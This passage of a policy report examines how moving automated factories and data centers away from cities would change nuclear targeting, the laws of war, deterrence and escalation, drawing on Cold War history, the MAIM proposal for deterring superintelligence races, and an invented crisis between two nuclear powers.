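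Hurricane Maria, a much milder precedent, knocked out Puerto Rico's entire power grid in September 2017, and some residents waited most of a year for electricity. The island's government accepts an estimate of 2,975 deaths from the storm and its aftermath over the next six months, or about 0.1 percent of the population. The same share of the US population would be more than 300,000 people. Puerto Rico also received fuel, generators and medicine from outside, while a country under nuclear attack might get very little help.

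The number of indirect deaths would depend heavily on which plants the attacker chose. City dwellers could do without a missile factory but not without the power stations that run their water pumps. Stocks of food and medicine in the cities and generators for hospitals and waterworks would save lives at modest cost. Automation could make it harder to improvise, though, because few residents would know how to do the lost machines' work by hand.

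### Distinction and proportionality

Two main rules in the laws of war limit attacks. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids attacking a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

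The United States has not ratified the protocol, and Britain and France joined on the understanding that its new rules did not cover nuclear weapons. But the US government accepts that the principles of distinction and proportionality apply to its nuclear forces. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake.

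Officials have long justified striking cities by pointing to the military and industrial targets in them. In May 1945 a committee advising President Truman on the atomic bomb agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. Truman later told the public that Hiroshima was a military base. American planners used the same reasoning in the 1970s, when they dropped population "per se" from their objectives. *The Effects of Nuclear War* says that in a large American attack on Soviet military and economic targets, "population would in fact be struck", although killing people would not be an objective in itself.

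Moving industry out of cities would make some strikes easier to justify. An airburst over an isolated missile factory with no staff might kill very few civilians, so even a modest military advantage could outweigh the harm. A government that put the factory there would also be following the protocol's rule to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas as far as feasible.

However, a factory is not automatically a lawful target because it is remote. A factory that makes only insulin is civilian property wherever it is. The United States claims the right to attack industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, but many other governments and lawyers reject this claim. Automated production could make civilian and military targets even harder to distinguish if the same data center ran hospitals and guided drones, or if a factory could switch from tractors to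 weapons by loading new software.

Attackers would also have to consider people far from the plant. Surface bursts that killed millions downwind would be very hard to call proportionate, and some of the victims might be in neutral countries. *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, published in Scientific American in 1988, concluded that a large attack on American strategic forces would be difficult to distinguish from a deliberate attack on the population. Lawyers disagree about how many indirect deaths an attacker must consider, but the protocol separately protects food supplies, waterworks and other things civilians need to survive.

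Strikes on cities would become harder to justify as factories left, because an attacker could no longer claim to be aiming at them. Ministries, command posts and ports might still be military objectives, so a government that kept its military headquarters in the capital would leave its enemies a legal argument for striking there. Without such targets, an attacker might claim a right of reprisal, which is a right to commit an otherwise illegal act to make an enemy stop its own violations. The protocol forbids reprisals against civilians, but the United States does not consider itself bound by this prohibition.

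## Would attacks on remote industry be easier to threaten and to start?

A nuclear threat deters only if the adversary thinks someone might carry it out. A president who destroys an enemy's capital can expect to lose cities in return, so the enemy may doubt that the president would give the order, especially in a dispute over a distant island. A threat to attack automated factories in an uninhabited valley would be easier to believe, and the attack would be easier to start. It would probably kill far fewer people, and the enemy would have a reason not to retaliate against cities, since it could still lose its own.

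Suppose an adversary values its largest cities at 100 and its remote plants at 30. It sees a 5 percent chance of an order to attack the cities and a 40 percent chance of an order to attack the plants. Its expected loss is 5 from the threat to the cities and 12 from the threat to the plants, so the threat to the plants deters more. But if deterrence fails, an attack on the plants is eight times as likely as an attack on the cities.

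### McNamara's proposal to spare cities

American officials were looking for more believable threats long before anyone expected automated factories. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, a speech at the University of Michigan, McNamara (1962) described a plan to spare Soviet cities while keeping enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet society "if driven to it." Missile submarines suited this reserve because an attacker could not easily destroy them.

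The plan required one government to control all the weapons. If an ally fired a few missiles at Soviet cities on its own, the Soviet Union would have little reason to go on sparing Western ones. McNamara also argued that a small independent force was a poor deterrent, because using it against a great power's cities would be "tantamount to suicide" and using it against military targets would barely affect the war. If industry were remote, a country with fifty warheads still could not disarm a great power, but it might destroy the few plants that much of the great power's production depended on, without killing millions of people.

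In *Our New Strategy*, a 1962 magazine article based partly on an interview with McNamara, Alsop asked whether a final showdown would force Americans to choose between "nuclear holocaust and surrender." According to *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), an introduction to the text from the Air & Space Forces Association, McNamara's speech proposing an alternative caused a furor because the public feared that "limited war" would make nuclear use more likely. McNamara soon played the idea down and adopted assured destruction, though planning for smaller attacks continued.

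### The limited options of the 1970s

In 1970 President Nixon asked whether a president under nuclear attack should have only "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians." The physicist Richard Garwin thought the question was misleading. In testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), he pointed out that a president could already fire Minuteman missiles singly or in small numbers at targets chosen beforehand.

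The Pentagon's guidance of April 1974 set detailed requirements for large attacks but described limited ones, using a few missiles, only in general terms. Burr suggests that officials may have struggled to think of realistic limited attacks. A remote, automated arms complex would have been an obvious target for one, since it would have had military value and few people living nearby.

Supporters of limited options mainly wanted to make American promises to allies more believable. In 1969 Air Force general Richard Yudkin argued that such options would help with commitments "not directly related to national survival." He conceded that the first nuclear explosions would create pressure for an all-out attack, but expected the pressure against one to be stronger in both Washington and Moscow.

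Burr documents other officials' doubts. John Meyer, who headed the Strategic Air Command, did not expect the Soviet Union to regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, warned that either side could escalate by misreading the other. A Pentagon study found that American command centers were too vulnerable to manage a limited nuclear war. Members of the State Department's planning staff feared that talk of controlled escalation would weaken deterrence and make officials overconfident. Kissinger wrote on their paper that it was good but he disagreed with much of it.

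The new doctrine can both strengthen deterrence and make nuclear war more likely. Senator Proxmire opened the 1976 hearing by noting that some experts expected the first effect and others the second, and said, "Well, it can't be both ways". But a more believable threat may discourage some challenges and also make each remaining challenge more dangerous. If usable options halved the number of challenges but made each one five times as likely to turn nuclear, nuclear attacks would become two and a half times as likely.

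Another physicist, Wolfgang Panofsky, told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that to keep an attack on the United States limited, the Soviet Union would have to leave American nuclear forces able to fight, avoid disrupting society and communications, launch from sites plainly built for small strikes, and announce the nature of the attack in advance. He called the idea absurd. Remote industry would make some of these conditions easier to meet, because a missile could destroy an isolated arms plant without hitting a city or a missile silo. The Soviet Union would still need the separate launch sites and the advance warning. An attack on a data center that also carried civilian communications would fail the condition on communications even if nobody lived nearby.

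Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, raised a different objection at the same hearing. He could imagine Soviet leaders starting a controlled nuclear war against military targets, but not one against industry that left the enemy's forces alone. A country attacked this way could still strike back with all its forces. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war by hitting ordinary factories. It applies less to a conventional attack, or to an attack on a plant whose output would soon change the military balance.

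### Bombers at city airfields

Schelling's *Dispersal, Deterrence, and Damage* (1961) analyzed the opposite arrangement, moving military targets into cities. Planners had proposed sending some of America's alert bombers to the airfields of large cities. This would have given the Soviet Union more targets to destroy in a first strike without requiring new American bases. But bombers on alert are urgent targets, so an enemy that might otherwise have spared those cities would have had to hit them at once. The move would have made war less likely but more destructive if it came.

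Schelling concluded that choosing between the two policies required estimating how likely each was to prevent war and how bad each kind of war would be. *Letter to the Editor—Comments Suggested by Schelling's Paper*, a reply in the same journal, credited him with also raising the broader issue of whether a war had to be "sheer blind destructiveness."

Moving factories out of cities reverses the trade. Suppose that an attack on industry would kill *c* people while the factories are in cities, and *d* people once they are remote. Suppose also that an attack on remote industry has a chance *x* of leading to attacks on cities, which would kill another *c*. Moving the factories then lowers the expected number of deaths as long as the chance of an attack on industry rises by a factor of less than

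*c* ÷ (*d* + *x* × *c*).

| Deaths from the attack on remote plants (*d*) | Chance that cities follow (*x*) | Increase in the chance of attack that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 50 times |
| 1 million | 20% | 4.5 times |
| 10 million | 20% | 2.5 times |
| 1 million | 80% | 1.2 times |

The table assumes 50 million deaths in the cities. If attacks on remote plants nearly always stayed limited, separation would save lives even if it made such attacks much more common. If they usually led to attacks on cities, a small increase in attacks on the plants would cancel the benefit. Fallout and shortages could raise *d* well above the number of people living near the plants.

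The comparison with Schelling's bombers is imperfect. An attacker has to destroy a bomber on alert immediately, because it may take off within minutes, but can destroy most factories later. Factories in cities are therefore a weaker reason to attack the cities early than bombers there would be, and moving the factories out removes only that weaker reason.

### Building data centers where rivals can hit them

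Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose remote siting to make a different kind of deterrence safer. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that tries to gain a monopoly on power by building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. If every major power expects sabotage, perhaps none will try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

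Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a model's training and escalate to physical attacks on data centers and power supplies. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments agree beforehand on the order of these steps, called an escalation ladder, so that a hacked computer is not mistaken for the start of a world war. They also recommend building data centers far from population centers, so that even a missile strike need not kill many civilians.

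Delaney lists possible Chinese actions against American AI in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on training and data centers
- sabotage that nobody can trace, such as hiring criminals to cut cables
- repeated assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
- small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electronics across the country

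Remote siting matters most for missile strikes, both conventional and nuclear. A hacker can reach a data center in a city about as easily as one in a desert, and an electromagnetic pulse covers both.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's judgment, but multiplying them shows how quickly the argument weakens when each step is only fairly likely.

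Critics disagree about which part is weakest. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals cannot see enough of each other's projects to know when to act. Delaney argues that no single event makes an AI project intolerable, so a country could expand its computing a little at a time without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike. Unclear limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which flights into its airspace NATO would shoot down, and this uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful.

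The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that a country could fire missiles at many data centers without starting a full-scale war, and doubts that governments would dare to try. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI deterrence works only if all the important governments already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who "doesn't get the word." The paper counts escalation as a real drawback of AI deterrence, but notes that an unrestrained race would raise the same risk.

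Governments would treat a remote site differently depending on whether they wanted to make sabotage safe or prevent it. Delaney suggests that those who favor mutual sabotage should accept imperfect cybersecurity, because a rival that can stop a project by hacking has less reason to use missiles. Those who want the United States to race ahead should harden its data centers and promise severe retaliation for any attack. If that promise were credible, it would remove much of the benefit of remote siting, because an attack that killed nobody could still lead to a large war.

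In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match human abilities. CNAS (2026) urged American officials to run a simulation of how they might keep China from building AGI and when they would step in. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented this as a call to consider attacks on Chinese data centers.

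Hu Xijin (2026), a retired Chinese newspaper editor with a large online following, replied that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war. He said it should respond by striking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, and also targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. Hu reported that Jacob Stokes, who led the CNAS report, had acknowledged that an attack could draw the two countries into all-out war.

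The proposed response does not depend on how many people live near the data center. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but if Chinese leaders think similarly, they would care more that an attack hit Chinese territory than how many people it killed. Remote siting would then do less to prevent escalation than Hendrycks and colleagues hope.

### Plants that an enemy might want to hit early

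An attacker has more reason to destroy arms factories early if their output will matter soon. Large stockpiles delay that point, which makes the factories less tempting targets in a crisis. In 1976 Garwin proposed that the United States stockpile 100,000 conventional cruise missiles, enough to fire 1,000 a day for about three months. Factories would be ready to make 1,000 a day after a three-month delay. An enemy that destroyed those factories on the first day would see little effect until the stockpile ran out. If the stockpile lasted only ten days and automated factories could speed up within a week, the enemy would have a strong reason to strike them before the fighting began.

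A factory that makes missile interceptors could be more dangerous still. If a country can count on 400 of its nuclear warheads surviving an attack, and its rival needs four interceptors to stop each one reliably, a plant making ten interceptors a day would produce enough in 160 days. This report assumes that retaliation continues to work, but the country's leaders would not know that as they watched the plant. They might bomb it while they still trusted their own forces to deter a reply. The bombing would kill fewer people if the plant were in a desert rather than a city, which would make the decision easier.

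Fear of a rival's growth could create similar pressure even if the rival made no weapons. If two countries start out equal and one doubles its industry every year while the other takes five years to double, the first country's industry will be more than five times as large as the second's after three years. A leader of the slower country who expected this might prefer to attack now, when the rival has 100 robot factories, rather than in three years, when it would have 800.

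But a single attack would delay such a fast-growing rival only briefly. To stop it from pulling ahead, the attacker would have to attack repeatedly or hit a bottleneck such as chip plants, and either would look more like a general war than a limited strike. The slower country also has a reason to wait if Fearon is right that its nuclear forces will protect it from invasion however rich the rival becomes. Its leaders would have less need to attack factories if they were confident of that protection, and more if they feared that the rival's growth would soon pay for effective missile defenses.

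### Promises to allies

Allies have long wondered whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs. According to Burr, officials at a February 1969 National Security Council meeting privately recognized that American nuclear guarantees were weak. McNamara had partly addressed the problem in 1962 by asking Europe for more conventional forces, because a nuclear response to a small attack might be "simply not believable."

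An ally would find a threat against an aggressor's remote factories easier to believe. The United States could also answer the loss of an island or a border province by attacking those factories, which would be a smaller step than attacking a capital. But the aggressor could make the same threat against American factories, and the ally might worry that the two large countries would destroy a few of each other's plants and then settle the dispute at its expense. An ally whose industry was still in its cities would have more to lose than either large country from a war in which industry was the target.

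New data centers could also add to what the United States has to defend. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect giant campuses to become high-value targets and new computing hubs to affect defense planning, especially in the Indo-Pacific. An attack on an American company's campus in an allied country would hit American property on the ally's territory. The two governments would have to decide whether their alliance covered such an attack, either beforehand or under pressure afterward.

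### An invented crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, Corvia and Delmark, can each destroy the other's largest cities, no matter which strikes first. Delmark has moved most of its arms production into a desert and under mountains. Corvia has moved some of its data centers, but most of its arms plants are still on the edges of cities. Delmark blockades an island that Corvia has promised to defend.

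Corvia fires conventional cruise missiles at a desert factory that makes the drones enforcing the blockade, killing six technicians. If the factory had been in a suburb, the missiles might have killed hundreds of people, and Corvia's leaders might not have fired them. Separating industry from cities therefore makes this first step more likely.

It may also make the strike easier to ignore. Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in the Syrian desert in 2007 but did not admit responsibility for more than a decade, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Because there were few witnesses and Israel did not boast publicly, Syria's leaders could avoid retaliating without obvious humiliation. But Syria had no nuclear weapons and little prospect of winning a war with Israel, so its restraint may be a poor guide to how Delmark would respond, since Delmark has a nuclear arsenal and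 a blockade to maintain.

Delmark decides to retaliate by destroying a Corvian drone factory. The nearest equivalent to the factory it lost is beside a port, and the attack kills 400 people. Delmark's government calls this an equal response because it has destroyed one factory for another, but Corvia's public compares the 400 deaths with the six in the original attack. The exchange would have been easier to keep even if both countries had moved their plants. When only one country does, the other has no comparable remote plants to attack in return.

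Long-range missiles add another danger, because Corvia cannot tell from radar whether an approaching missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the missile is clearly heading for an isolated factory, Corvia's leaders have some reason to wait to see what it carries. They have less reason if the factory is near missile silos or a command bunker, which are often in remote areas too. Remote industry therefore needs to be far from nuclear forces as well as from cities.

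**A nuclear strike on a buried site.** Corvia learns that a factory under one of Delmark's mountains is making interceptors. Corvia blocks the entrances with conventional missiles, but machines clear them within days. Its generals then propose using a single nuclear warhead. Because the factory is buried, a nuclear weapon is the surest way to destroy it. The proposal seems less terrible because no town is nearby, although fallout could still reach distant cities.

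Corvia's leaders might tell themselves that one warhead on one mountain is a limited attack. But Delmark's leaders would know that a nuclear weapon had exploded on their territory and destroyed the factory protecting them against further attack, so they could reasonably suspect that Corvia was preparing a larger strike. Meyer's and Colby's doubts from the 1970s matter most here, because Delmark could infer very little from the low death toll about what Corvia would do next.

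Delmark can now destroy a remote Corvian data center with a nuclear weapon, threaten a city or attack one. If Corvia had no remote sites, Delmark would have fewer options between doing nothing and killing hundreds of thousands of people. By Schelling's reasoning about hostages, Delmark also has good reason to spare the cities for now, because its surviving forces can destroy them later.

Even if both sides attack only remote factories, the losses may become intolerable to one of them. If Delmark has 5,000 sites and Corvia has 300, and each destroys 100 of the other's, Delmark loses 2 percent of its sites and Corvia loses a third. Corvia might then threaten Delmark's cities to stop the attacks. Delmark would find it easier to keep the fighting limited to remote sites because it is losing a smaller share of its industry.

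After Corvia's first attack, three more steps lead to the destruction of cities. If each step has an even chance of following the one before, one crisis in eight ends with cities destroyed. If each has a one-in-four chance, one in 64 does. Separation probably lowers the chance of each later step but raises the chance of the first attack, and nobody has evidence precise enough to say which effect is larger.

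### Siting agreements and bans on hardening

Governments could agree to build certain plants only in remote areas, for instance at least 50 kilometers from any town of 20,000 people and 100 kilometers from any missile silo. Satellites could check the locations of large data centers and factories, though not always what happens inside them. An agreement would be easiest to reach before companies built the plants. It would also need a rule for what happens if a town grows around a remote site.

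Countries with little empty land, such as Singapore and the Netherlands, would object because they have no sites as remote as those in Inner Mongolia or Nevada. Local opposition to data centers would also make it hard for a democratic government to promise where companies would build.

A ban on hardening would preserve each side's ability to destroy the other's plants with conventional weapons. That could prevent the third step in the crisis above, because Corvia would not need a nuclear warhead to destroy the interceptor factory. The ban would also support mutual sabotage of AI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 rested on a similar idea, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002.

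The idea has two serious weaknesses. First, protecting factories may deter an attacker that would otherwise be tempted to strike early. Second, governments have other reasons to protect a plant, including storms, terrorists and neighbors with drones. The United Arab Emirates is planning hardened sites because Iran has attacked data centers in the Gulf, and persuading the Emirates to give them up for the sake of stability between larger powers would be hard. A narrower agreement might cover only the deepest sites, where an attacker that couldn't succeed with conventional weapons would be most likely to turn to nuclear ones.

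### Sanctuaries

Governments could also declare some targets off limits. The simplest choice would be the cities themselves, in a modern version of McNamara's proposal. Others might include power stations that run urban water pumps, or factories that make medicine. India and Pakistan have a narrow agreement of this kind, made in 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, through several military crises.

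Burr describes "withholds" in the 1969 American war plan that let a president exclude command centers in Moscow and Beijing from an attack, or leave out whole countries. A secret withhold gives the adversary no reason for restraint before the war, because the adversary does not know about it. A public promise to spare certain targets does give it a reason, but the adversary also learns from it where to put the things it most wants to protect. If both sides promised to spare water pumps and the power stations that run them, each would be tempted to connect a weapons plant to one of those power stations.

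Any sanctuary also somewhat weakens the threat of punishment. A leader who was sure that cities would remain safe might take more risks with factories. McNamara avoided this problem by keeping a reserve force aimed at Soviet cities. A modern promise to spare cities would probably also have to bind each side only while the other kept it.

### Moving plants back among people

If attackers hesitate to kill civilians, the cheapest way to protect a factory may be to put it in a city. Mowshowitz notes that while some states might put data centers in remote places to keep a conflict limited, others have hidden and hardened military targets or placed them among civilians to use those civilians as human shields. The laws of war forbid using human shields, but a government seldom has to admit to it. Cities already have power, roads and engineers, so a government could build an arms plant there for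 ordinary commercial reasons and gain the protection anyway. A rival has no reason to suspect that Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing or the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis was put there to use civilians as shields, and it would have just as little proof of this if either building later began to serve the armed forces.

The temptation to move production back into cities would grow after the first strikes on remote plants. In the invented crisis, Delmark lost a desert factory partly because Corvia could destroy it without killing many people. Delmark's leaders might respond by moving small, valuable machines into warehouses in the capital. They could move robots and machine tools in days, but not a steelworks or a large data center. The most movable parts of an automated arms industry would then return to the cities during a crisis, while an enemy was looking for them.

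Human shielding works only against an enemy that cares about civilian deaths or fears the reaction to them. Against any other enemy, it puts more people in danger and provides a military reason to attack a city that might otherwise have been spared. A government deciding whether to put a plant in the desert or the capital therefore has to guess how its enemy will behave in a war, and the people living around the plant will suffer most of the harm if it guesses wrong.
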